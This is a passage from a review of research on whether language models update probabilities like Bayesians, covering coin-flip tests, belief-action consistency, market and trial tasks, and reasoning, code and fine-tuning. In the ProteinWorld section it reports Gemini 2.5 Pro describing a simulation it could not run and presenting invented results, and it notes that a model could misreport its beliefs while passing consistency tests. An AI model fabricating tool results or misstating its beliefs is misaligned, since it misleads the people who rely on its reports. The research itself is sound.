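The low rate within a conversation is also hard to interpret, because a model that has just answered 50% can make its next answer consistent by subtracting from 100%, whether or not 50% was a good estimate. Some studies build a reference posterior from a model's own prior and likelihoods. If the model gives those figures in separate conversations, they may not reflect a single set of beliefs, and a poor match with its stated posterior could result from how it was asked rather than how it updates. Filbry and colleagues avoid this problem by supplying the prior and likelihood themselves when they test accuracy against an external posterior.

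### Do stated beliefs explain actions?

The probability a model states might have no connection to what the model does. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of future events and then had them bet at market prices. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it at a price of 40 cents. Even the most consistent model bet on the side favoured by its measured belief no more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models mostly bet against their measured beliefs.

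The market price is evidence that the models had only when they bet. But a reasonable observer who moved from 60% towards the market's 40% would still end up above 40%, so the price could justify a smaller bet but not a bet on the other side.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that does not require knowing the model's preferences. In each of four medical tasks, the model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition in one conversation. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. The test checks two conditions that should hold if the stated probability is the belief behind the action.

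- Sufficiency: once the stated probability is known, the action should contain no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of illness but diagnoses only some of them. If those it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the others, its actions used information that the 30% left out.
- Monotonicity: as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill.

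The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, but often only slightly. Using the model's action as well as its stated probability to predict illness reduced the error by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Strict monotonicity held clearly in nine of the 16 combinations. Six were inconclusive, and Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated even the weaker form of the condition.

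Rounding could account for some of the failures of sufficiency. Suppose a model believes one patient has a 28% chance of disease and another has a 32% chance, but reports both as 30%. If it diagnoses only patients above 30%, it will diagnose the second patient but not the first, despite stating the same probability for both. Yamin and colleagues also note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass both tests, so passing would not prove that a stated belief is genuine.

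Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this kind of imprecision by treating every answer as a noisy sign of one underlying belief. They asked each model for 16 outputs about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. The outputs included probabilities, bets, and decisions with stated penalties for errors. For example, acting only when the probability is above 33% is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

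Researchers inferred a single number for each case from some of the model's outputs and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, this number predicted the order of the remaining outputs correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the underlying belief, especially in those models. In weaker models, answers to different questions sometimes reflected the same underlying belief but on inconsistent numerical scales. Such a model could rank cases correctly and still look extreme under one question and conservative under another.

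This result is compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues, because a single number can predict a model's answers about the current evidence without determining how those answers will change with more evidence.

### What to fix and report before calling a model extreme

A claim that a model is too extreme should include how its belief was measured, as in "too extreme in its next-token probabilities". The coin test of Gupta and colleagues, for example, supports a claim about token probabilities but not about the percentages that the same models would state. A broader claim needs at least two ways of measuring the belief, with errors that are in the same direction and larger than the variation between wordings of the question.

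The best readout depends on the purpose of the study. Experimenters should test the percentages a model states if people will rely on them, but should give more weight to the model's decisions if it will be used to make decisions.

Experimenters should choose how to obtain the model's probability estimate before seeing the results, and publish the exact prompt, including how the evidence is presented and where the question appears. They also have to state whether the model reasoned before answering and whether related questions were asked in the same conversation. If they use token probabilities, they should report the total probability assigned to valid answers and the results for each order of the options.

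A control question can help separate errors in the readout from errors in the updating. The experimenter tells the model that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, then asks about the next toss in the same way as in the main test. The model has nothing to infer, so an answer of 0.95 would mean that the readout itself exaggerates. The control is less reliable when the belief is read from the model's continuation. Llama-3.1-8B's continuation almost ignored a stated rate but followed a written-out record of tosses, so failing the control would not show that the model had misjudged the tosses.

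## Are language models' estimates too extreme or too conservative?

Published results vary by model and task. In Samanta and colleagues' coin test, smaller models usually adjusted their estimates too little, while larger ones often adjusted them too much. Gupta and colleagues found that small models updated fairly well on the flips but started with estimates strongly biased toward heads. In a task about financial markets, two models sometimes put nearly all their probability on a state that was improbable under the reference posterior.

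The newest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5, came out in 2025, and both coin tests used open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. The results are therefore not evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### A preference for heads

Gupta and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, Phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMoE, most in both base and instruction-tuned versions. They gave each model an unfinished sentence, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and recorded its probabilities for "heads" and "tails", rescaled to add up to one. They used 50 wordings to reduce the influence of any single one. They measured error by total variation distance, which for two outcomes is the absolute difference between the model's probability of heads and the correct one.

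Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. This may be partly because "heads" is more common in text than "tails", which is rare enough that some of the models have no single token for it.

The researchers then told the models the coin's bias, with a sentence like "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." This had little effect on the base models, which gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever the stated figure was. A model that always gives heads 70% has a distance of 0.5 when the stated figure is 20% and 0 when it is 70%, so a small distance at stated figures near 70% does not show that the model used the statement. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially at 0% and 100%, where they only had to name the certain outcome.

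Showing the models actual flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips were enough to bring Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version noticeably closer to the coin's rate, although a gap remained after 100. Some gap is unavoidable because the target was the coin's rate rather than the posterior. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, an exact Bayesian with a uniform prior is off by an average of 12 percentage points after three flips and 3 points after 100.

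Gupta and colleagues also compared Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Size made little difference to how well the models used the flips. In the test with a rate of 20%, the largest model was usually further from the correct distribution than the smaller ones.

### Is the prior to blame?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires and that most of their errors come from poor priors. If so, the same prior should make a model too extreme on some coins and too conservative on others. Suppose a model starts at 70% heads and holds that belief as firmly as if it had seen ten flips, which is a Beta(7, 3) prior. After seven heads in ten flips it answers 14/20, or 0.70. After three heads in ten it answers 10/20, or 0.50. Measured against the posterior from a uniform prior, the first answer is slightly too extreme, with an extremity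 score of 0.57, and the second is much too conservative, with a score of 0.11.

The influence of a prior should also fade as evidence accumulates. If a model starts with a 70% estimate for heads and still answers 30% after seeing 20 heads in 100 flips, it must be giving its prior as much weight as 25 flips. A weaker prior would put the estimate closer to the observed 20%.

The researchers' own measurements suggest that discounting older flips is a second source of error. They showed the models sequences of 100 flips in which the coin's rate fell from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through, then fitted the version of Bayes' rule that discounts older flips. The fitted discount factor was below 1 for all eight models they report, ranging from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. They note that instruction tuning generally lowers the factor, which is true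 of the Gemma and Llama pairs but not of the Mistral pair.

These factors make it possible to convert the published fits into extremity scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, starting from a uniform prior, three tails followed by seven heads give a Beta(5.22, 1.37) distribution, so the estimate is its mean, 5.22/6.59, or 0.79. Under the Beta(8, 4) posterior, F(0.79) is about 0.82. The table gives the estimate for each order, with its extremity score in brackets.

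| Model | Discount factor | Seven heads, then three tails | Three tails, then seven heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior mean | 1 | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.67 (0.47) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.911 | 0.59 (0.27) | 0.76 (0.74) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.881 | 0.55 (0.20) | 0.79 (0.82) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.690 | 0.31 (0.006) | 0.94 (0.997) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.466 | 0.10 (below 0.001) | 0.995 (above 0.999) |

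These estimates come from the fitted rule, not from recorded answers. They show that a model that gives less weight to earlier flips can look conservative or extreme after the same ten flips, depending on which came last. Averaging over many random orders would hide much of this effect.

Discounting early flips is an updating error if the coin's rate is fixed, and a better prior would not correct it. Some discounting is correct if the rate can change, as it did in these sequences. But one change in a hundred flips hardly justifies a factor of 0.466, which gives the latest flip more than half the total weight. The conclusion that priors are the main source of error is therefore more convincing for the models with factors near 0.9 than for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

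Gupta and colleagues also used the CDF value directly, calling it the "extremity" of a model's estimate, so their experiment is a closer precedent for the extremity score than Samanta and colleagues' coin test. They tested whether estimates depend on attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. The correlations between attention and the CDF value were 0.02 and −0.03 for the two parts of the sequence.

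However, they did not reverse the CDF value for coins that favour tails, so opposite effects on heads-favouring and tails-favouring coins could cancel and leave a correlation near zero.

### Small models near the middle, larger ones past the posterior

Samanta and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. Each model saw runs of 100 flips from coins whose probability of heads was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. In the main version, each flip arrived in a separate message, with a scripted "Noted." in place of the model's reply. The last message also gave the total heads and tails, so the models did not have to count.

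In the prompt, the researchers described a coin with an unknown bias and asked for a prediction of the next flip, allowing only the answers A and B. They read the probabilities of the two letters, repeated the question with the meanings of A and B swapped, and averaged the two probabilities of heads. They then compared this average with the posterior mean under a uniform prior.

The models' estimates for the three coins generally moved apart as the flips accumulated, more clearly in larger models. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to the middle, while larger models' estimates often went too far towards 0 or 1. A preference for heads cannot explain this overshooting, because it would push the estimates for all three coins upwards, and the larger models overshot in both directions.

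The error varied between coins. Llama 8B's average distance from the posterior mean was 6.6, 12.1 and 24.9 percentage points for the three rates, and 14.5 points overall. On the same coins, a model that always answered 0.5 would average about 18 points, and one that put all its probability on whichever side was ahead would average about 32.

Even the smallest of these errors is large relative to the uncertainty that 100 flips leave. Suppose the coin with a rate of 0.75 lands heads 75 times. The posterior is Beta(76, 26), with a mean of 76/102, or 0.745. An estimate that is 6.6 points too high is 0.811, and the coin-toss identity gives its CDF value:

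F(0.811) = P(at least 76 heads in 101 tosses of a coin with rate 0.811) ≈ 0.94

The median is above one half, so the extremity score is also 0.94. An estimate 6.6 points too low would be 0.679 and would score about 0.07. Both estimates are just inside the posterior's central 90% interval. An estimate off by 24.9 points in either direction would be far outside it.

Samanta and colleagues also gave the models the same flips in a single message. The smaller the model, the more this changed its estimates, and the change was largest for Qwen 3B. To find out why, they varied the number of flips in each message to Qwen 3B.

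| Flips per message | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 15.3 |
| 25 | 17.7 |
| 50 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 18.2 |

The error did not rise steadily with the number of messages, so Samanta and colleagues attribute it to how short items are split across messages rather than to conversation itself. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

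The first row also does not entirely fit the description of small models as conservative. Any estimate between 0.5 and the posterior mean has a smaller error than an estimate of 0.5. With one flip per message, Qwen 3B's average error was well above the 18 points that always answering 0.5 would give, so some of its estimates must have been past the posterior mean or on the wrong side of 0.5.

The scoring method could make a model look more cautious than it was. If A and B together received less than 1% of the probability, the program recorded an estimate of 0.5. A model that gave the letter A the same high probability regardless of its meaning would also average 0.5 once the researchers swapped the meanings of A and B. Estimates near 0.5 can therefore result from trouble with the answer format as well as from updating too little on the evidence.

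The larger models may also have overshot because the prompt asked them to predict the flip rather than give a probability. As in the marble test, a model may then have put most of its probability on its best guess.

### Market reports with an exact posterior

The strength of the evidence is easy to calculate in a coin test, but Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, uses evidence in words. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini each read 520 invented market scenarios five times. Every scenario stated a prior over three states (bull, bear and crisis) and gave five pieces of evidence, about company earnings, credit, funding, economic activity and market volatility. The model had to answer with one letter, and Dixon recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. The reference posterior came from a separate probability model that specified how likely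 each piece of evidence was in each state.

In one scenario, earnings were strong, credit spreads were tight, funding was normal, the economy was expanding and volatility was elevated. Both models were nearly certain of a bear market, while the reference posterior strongly favoured a bull market.

| | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Reference posterior | 0.941 | 0.059 | below 0.001 |
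| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.026 | 0.974 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.003 | 0.997 | below 0.001 |

The extremity score does not apply to three separate states, but the log-odds slope does if we compare bull with bear. The prior log odds are ln(0.500/0.300), or 0.51, and the reference log odds are 2.77. GPT-4.1-mini's are −3.62:

slope = (−3.62 − 0.51) ÷ (2.77 − 0.51) ≈ −1.8

The slope for GPT-4o-mini is −2.8. Both beliefs moved in the wrong direction, so neither "extreme" nor "conservative" describes the error well. The models' answers are far from one half, but they are not exaggerated versions of the correct answer.

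The errors in this scenario are much larger than average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the reference posterior is 0.52 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with averages of 0.19 and 0.15 on the 100 scenarios that Dixon held back for testing. On those scenarios, GPT-4.1-mini's most probable state was right in 65% of measurements and GPT-4o-mini's in 72%. The models also consistently underestimated the probability of the bull state, which averaged 0.40 under the reference posterior but only 0.18 in GPT-4.1-mini's answers and 0.16 in GPT-4o-mini's.

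Poor updating doesn't necessarily explain all of this. The prompt gave the prior, the evidence and a description of each state, but not the likelihoods behind the reference posterior. The description of a bear market mentioned elevated volatility and normal-to-tighter funding, which both appeared in the scenario. A model that matched these phrases to the scenario could reasonably have given them more weight than the reference does. The prompt also told the model to select exactly one state, so its letter probabilities may again have reflected a best guess.

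The letter probabilities were still informative. Dixon used 240 of the scenarios to fit a formula that converts them into estimates of the posterior. On the test scenarios, this conversion reduced the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the reference posterior by about 80% for GPT-4.1-mini and 76% for GPT-4o-mini. In the scenario above, GPT-4.1-mini's converted estimate was 0.805 for a bull market and 0.194 for a bear market. That estimate has a slope of 0.40, so it is in the right direction but conservative.

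The spread of the models' unconverted probabilities did not indicate how uncertain they should have been. In a companion paper on the same scenarios, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon measures spread by entropy, which is zero when one state has all the probability and highest when every state is equally probable. The entropy of the unconverted probabilities had a correlation of about zero with the entropy of the reference posterior, so a nearly certain answer did not indicate strong evidence. After conversion, the correlation was 0.74.

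Repeating the question would not have helped much either. Less than 2% of the squared error left after conversion came from variation between the five repeats, and the rest was the same each time.

### Trials and poker

Cheng and colleagues compared language models' stated beliefs with a posterior in a persuasion game based on criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. Each of six models (Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4) played the court and received the evidence in three rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated how strongly each piece of evidence pointed towards guilt or innocence, and human raters largely agreed with its ratings. For trials whose pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the researchers combined these ratings into an approximate posterior.

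The larger models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with this posterior, and the smaller models' beliefs correlated more weakly. But correlation doesn't measure whether beliefs are too extreme or too conservative. If a model always moved only a third of the way from 0.5 to the posterior, its answers would be severely conservative but perfectly correlated with the posterior. The models also saw only the evidence, not the ratings, so their beliefs could differ from the posterior because they judged a witness statement to be more or less damning, rather than because they updated incorrectly.

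The game's verdicts show how strongly each model reacted to the evidence. Some courts saw the evidence favouring conviction first, and others saw the same evidence in reverse order. These are the first-round conviction rates for models prompted to follow Bayes' rule.

| Model | Prosecution's evidence first | Defence's evidence first | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.0% | 21.9% | 65 |
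| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.9% | 24.2% | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.5% | 56.1% | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 31.2% | 16 |

Llama-3.1-8B reacted least, which fits the finding that small models adjust their estimates too little in coin problems. But nobody has calculated how large the differences should be, and a verdict depends on the model's threshold for conviction as well as its belief about guilt.

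Cheng and colleagues also report that the order of the evidence affected verdicts more than it should, and they compare this to a human bias towards first impressions. The first-round rates cannot show this bias, because the two groups of courts had seen different evidence by then. A difference would violate Bayes' rule only after the last round, when both groups had seen all the evidence. If early evidence does count for more, this is the opposite of the forgetting that Gupta and colleagues found with coins.

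In Ilanyan and Jain's poker experiment, Llama-3.1-70B was conservative, updating too little on the opponent's actions. Its beliefs were closer to the posterior based only on the cards, which served as the prior for those actions, than to the posterior that also included them. Across 1,084 beliefs, the difference between the two distances was small (95% interval 0.011 to 0.017) but unlikely to be due to chance.

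### Why the results differ

In both coin tests, flips usually moved a model's estimate in the right direction but did not reliably bring it to the posterior. Gupta and colleagues attribute the error to the prior, while Samanta and colleagues attribute it to the size of the updates. The choice of models explains part of this disagreement. Apart from the Pythia family, Gupta and colleagues tested no model larger than about 8 billion parameters, so they could easily have missed the overshooting that Samanta and colleagues found in larger models.

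The studies also seem to disagree about whether larger models are better. Samanta and colleagues found that larger models distinguish more clearly between coins, and Cheng and colleagues found that larger models' beliefs correlate more closely with the posterior. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested pretrained-only models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones update more coherently. But Gupta and colleagues found no benefit from size in the Pythia models.

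Most of this disagreement comes from differences between measures. Suppose the correct answers for three coins are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and a model answers 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95. The model distinguishes the coins clearly, and its answers are perfectly correlated with the correct ones, but two of the three are far too extreme. A model's probabilities can also be coherent and still too extreme, because coherence concerns whether they are consistent with each other rather than how close they are to an external reference. The Pythia result is harder to reconcile with that of Imran and colleagues, since both concern models without instruction tuning. The Pythia result may be specific to that model family or to coin flips.

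How the evidence is delivered matters mainly for small models. Qwen 3B's average error changed by 11 points when the same flips were split into messages differently. The effect was smaller for larger models, and Samanta and colleagues found that these models' errors remained when all the flips came in one message.

The readout is the more likely reason for the overshooting. Li and colleagues also gave models the counts of heads and tails, but asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. In the six models they ran themselves, the slopes of these answers ranged from 0.31 to 1.04. The ideal is 0.97, so some models moved too little but none overshot by much. Qwen3-32B, a successor to one of the larger models that Samanta and colleagues tested, had a slope of 0.98. However, these models are newer, which could also explain the difference. Asking one model both questions after the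 same counts would test this directly.

Differences in the evidence might explain why Llama-3.1-70B gave too little weight to an opponent's actions in poker, but differences in readout cannot. A coin landing heads has an obvious meaning for the coin's rate of heads, but a bet is informative only to an observer who can judge how often the opponent would make it with a weak hand. A model that judges this poorly will look conservative even if it combines prior and likelihood correctly. The market and trial tasks have the same ambiguity, because the models had to supply the likelihoods themselves.

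## Do reasoning, code and training bring estimates closer to the posterior?

Reasoning before answering can bring a language model's estimate very close to the posterior if the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihood. If the calculation is too hard to work through in text, the model also needs to run code. Training on examples has made small models choose more like a Bayesian, but there is less evidence that it corrects their probabilities.

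### Identifying invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues avoided the ambiguity of the market and trial tasks by stating the likelihoods in the prompt. In their ProteinWorld test, a model identifies a fictional protein from measurements. Each world has eight types of protein, eight attributes and six experiments. In the simple version, every attribute follows a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the type of protein, and each experiment reveals the exact value of one attribute. The researchers generated five worlds and made each type the right answer once per world, for 40 runs in total.

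The likelihood of a measurement under a given type is the height of that type's normal curve at the measured value. Bayes' rule then gives the reference posterior. In a smaller example with four proteins and equal priors, the measured value was −1.466.

| Protein | Mean | Variance | Likelihood | Posterior | Gemma-4-31B, no reasoning | Gemma-4-31B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.784 | 0.430 | 0.354 | 0.967 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
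| Nebulase | 0.943 | 0.808 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.357 | 0.033 |
| Cryovitin | −0.122 | 0.016 | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Thalassogen | 1.227 | 0.209 | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B favoured the right protein but gave it far too low a probability. The log-odds slope for Xylocorein against Nebulase, which is the model's log-odds divided by the true posterior log-odds, was ln(0.643/0.357) ÷ ln(0.967/0.033), or about 0.17. With reasoning, the model wrote out the formula for the normal curve, evaluated it for each protein and reached the exact posterior.

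The full test gave similar results. Without reasoning, all five models (Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, Qwen-3.6-35B and two Gemma 4 models) were far from the posterior on average. The better ones often picked the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability, so their errors were not all conservative. The weaker ones did no better than chance. With reasoning, which three of the models support, KL divergence stayed close to zero regardless of how many experiments the models were shown. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut short when the model used up its reasoning budget. The models often used thousands of tokens to recheck a posterior that was already correct.

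The models also chose which experiment to run next, so a wrong belief could lead to a less informative experiment. Filbry and colleagues compared the probability each model gave the true protein with the probability given by an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. Without reasoning, every model's probability fell more than 30 percentage points below the exact Bayesian's, but Gemma-4-31B's kept up with it throughout when the model used reasoning.

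### When the posterior has no formula

In the harder version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another through squares and other nonlinear functions, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on at least two attributes. The likelihood is an average over all the attribute values a protein could have, and no formula gives that average. Filbry and colleagues estimated it by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing 30,000 random sets of attribute values for each protein and averaging the probability of the observed result over them.

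Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model tested on this version, gave estimates far from the reference when it could only reason. With access to Python, its divergence fell almost to zero and it identified proteins as accurately as the exact Bayesian did. An example with four proteins and two experiments shows the difference.

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
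|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

With reasoning only, Gemini correctly concluded that the problem needed a simulation. It had no way to run one, but it described doing so and reported invented results. When told not to simulate, it stopped inventing results but replaced varying quantities with their averages and ruled out two proteins that together had 42% of the posterior. With code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million draws per protein.

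Gemini's 0.847 for Somatoplexin came from a simulation it invented, not from weighing the evidence, so the number doesn't show that Gemini overreacts to evidence. Not every reasoning model does this. In the same situation, Gemma-4-31B went straight to a rough numerical approximation.

### Twenty Questions

For many real problems, nobody can state the likelihoods. Filbry and colleagues studied one such case, the game Twenty Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. They played 40 games, each with a different animal.

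They built the reference posterior from the model's own judgments. For each candidate animal and each question, they asked the model how probable a "yes" would be. Starting from equal priors, they multiplied the probabilities of the answers given in the game and rescaled the products to add up to one. They then compared this posterior with the model's judgment of how well each animal fitted all the answers at once.

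Suppose the model assigns each of ten answers a probability of 0.95 if the animal is an otter and 1 if it is a beaver. The product for the otter is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, so with only these two candidates the posterior for the otter is 0.37. A model that assigns the otter a single probability of 0.95 for the whole list gets a posterior of 0.49, because it applies the 0.95 once instead of ten times.

Reasoning reduced the divergence for all three models that could use it, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The test measures consistency with the model's own likelihoods, so a model that was wrong about otters in both steps could still score perfectly. Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers obtained the probabilities, because they used token probabilities for non-reasoning models and stated numbers for reasoning ones. In ProteinWorld they used stated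 numbers throughout, so that result is better evidence that reasoning itself helps.

The game also tested whether models still need outside help with Bayes' rule. An earlier system called BED-LLM gets only individual likelihoods from the model and calculates the rest itself. Given a single prompt describing the whole procedure, the three reasoning models identified animals about as well as BED-LLM did.

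### Newer models and the cost of a wrong belief

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt contained a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome. The model estimated the probability of the outcome for a new case and, in separate prompts, made decisions with stated costs. The probability depended only on how many features were present, and the table contained 50 cases for each number of features present.

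The researchers measured a wrong belief by how much it would raise the expected loss, calculated with the correct probability p*. Belief loss is the expected loss of the action implied by the model's stated probability minus that of the best action. The optimization residual is the expected loss of the action the model actually chose minus that of the implied action. The two add up to the total regret.

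Suppose a false alarm costs 3, a missed case costs 7 and p* is 0.4. The expected cost is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for acting and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for not acting. By its own estimate, a model that states a probability of 0.2 should not act, so its belief loss is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.0. If it acts anyway, the residual is −1.0 and the total regret is zero, even though the estimate is wrong.

With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort had no regret on any decision. With five features, Gemini and Claude made errors even at high effort, mostly in their beliefs. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often chose actions that did not fit its stated probabilities, even on the easiest tables. When Sun and colleagues supplied the probability and asked only for the decision, it chose the matching action 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning and reliably with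 medium reasoning.

An estimate can have zero belief loss and still be inexact. If the best action changes at 0.6 and at 0.7, estimates of 0.62 and 0.68 lead to the same decisions. The reference probability is the observed frequency, so 49 positive cases in 50 give a probability of 0.98. An observer who started from a uniform prior and used only those 50 cases would estimate 50/52, or 0.96.

These are among the newest models with published results on this kind of task, but they are not the strongest models of late 2026. The few results on later models are mostly good when the prompt gives all the numbers. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were already nearly exact on Jhang's base-rate problems.

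### People and models on the same evidence

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models in a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the button that favours red. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds.

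The researchers separated the gathering of evidence from its use. Inference loss measures how well a player uses the evidence it has:

inference loss = success rate of always naming the most probable button, given the player's own evidence − the player's actual success rate

Sampling loss measures how much the player lost by pressing uninformative buttons. It is the best achievable success rate, 0.68, minus the success rate in the first term above.

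Forty-six people completed 100 games each. Their sampling loss was 0.015 and their inference loss 0.058, so they named the right button in about 61% of games. Guessing at random with the same evidence would have given an inference loss of about 0.41. Some models did better than people and others did worse, depending largely on how much they reasoned.

| | Inference loss, low effort | Inference loss, high effort |
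|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.114 | 0.012 |
| GPT-5 | 0.156 | 0.019 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.228 | 0.022 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.088 | 0.025 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.215 | 0.058 |

Across the eight models tested at both levels, more reasoning reduced inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points but sampling loss by only 3.0. People showed the opposite pattern to the reasoning models, choosing their evidence well but losing more when they interpreted it.

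Inference loss depends only on the final choice, so it cannot show whether a belief was too extreme or whether the player used Bayes' rule. In one game, button A had shown three reds and one green, and button C had shown five reds and two greens. With low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b answered C and mentioned only two of C's five reds. With high reasoning effort, it calculated that A had been red in 75% of its results and C in 71%, and correctly answered A.

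A is also the most probable button under Bayes' rule. Each red multiplies a button's odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each green by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. This gives A a weight of 1.17 and C a weight of 0.76. B and D, with one red and one green each, have weights of 0.36, so the posterior for A is 0.44. But the model's method of comparing shares of red can pick the wrong button. A button with one red and no greens has a share of 100% and a weight of 1.8, while one with five reds and one green has a share of 83% and a weight of 3.8. The model would pick the first, although the second is about twice as probable.

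### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, might help a model weigh evidence better without writing out a calculation. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to recommend flights to a simulated user with hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user wanted.

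The Bayesian assistant, a program that computes the exact solution, keeps a probability for every possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities after each choice. By the last round, its recommendation matches the user's choice 81% of the time. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) report in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, an article about the work, that the original language models did much worse and often stopped improving after the first round. People improved more than most of the models but also did worse than the assistant.

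The researchers compared two sets of training examples. In "oracle teaching", the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In "Bayesian teaching", they contained the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. Both improved the models, but Bayesian teaching consistently worked better. This may be because the Bayesian assistant's recommendations depend only on evidence that the model can also see, whereas the oracle's depend on preferences that the evidence may not yet have revealed.

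After Bayesian teaching, the models made the same recommendation as the assistant about 80% of the time. The improvement carried over to two tasks that were not in the training, recommending hotels and shopping for real products on the web. An exact Bayesian program for web shopping would be hard to write, so the transfer to that task is the strongest sign that the models learned something more general than a rule about flights.

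Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on beliefs, decisions or both. Training on beliefs alone, with a reward of 1 − (p̂ − p*)² for a stated probability p̂, improved the stated probabilities but did not necessarily improve decisions. Training on decisions alone improved decisions without a matching improvement in stated probabilities. Training on both improved both, but the gains depended on asking the test questions in the same format as in training. Imitating people did not help in the button game either, where two Centaur models, which are Llama models fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments, performed close to chance.

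### What limits Bayesian fine-tuning

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what the flight training had changed inside the models, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. The model agreed with the assistant in 84% of cases after Bayesian teaching, 69% after oracle teaching, and about a third, the chance level, before training. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires.

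The researchers then looked for the user's preferences in the model's internal activations. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the activations, to recover the assistant's probabilities. For the beliefs held before the last round, the probes' average KL divergence from the assistant was 0.25 after Bayesian teaching and 0.40 after oracle teaching. A uniform guess would have had a divergence between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature.

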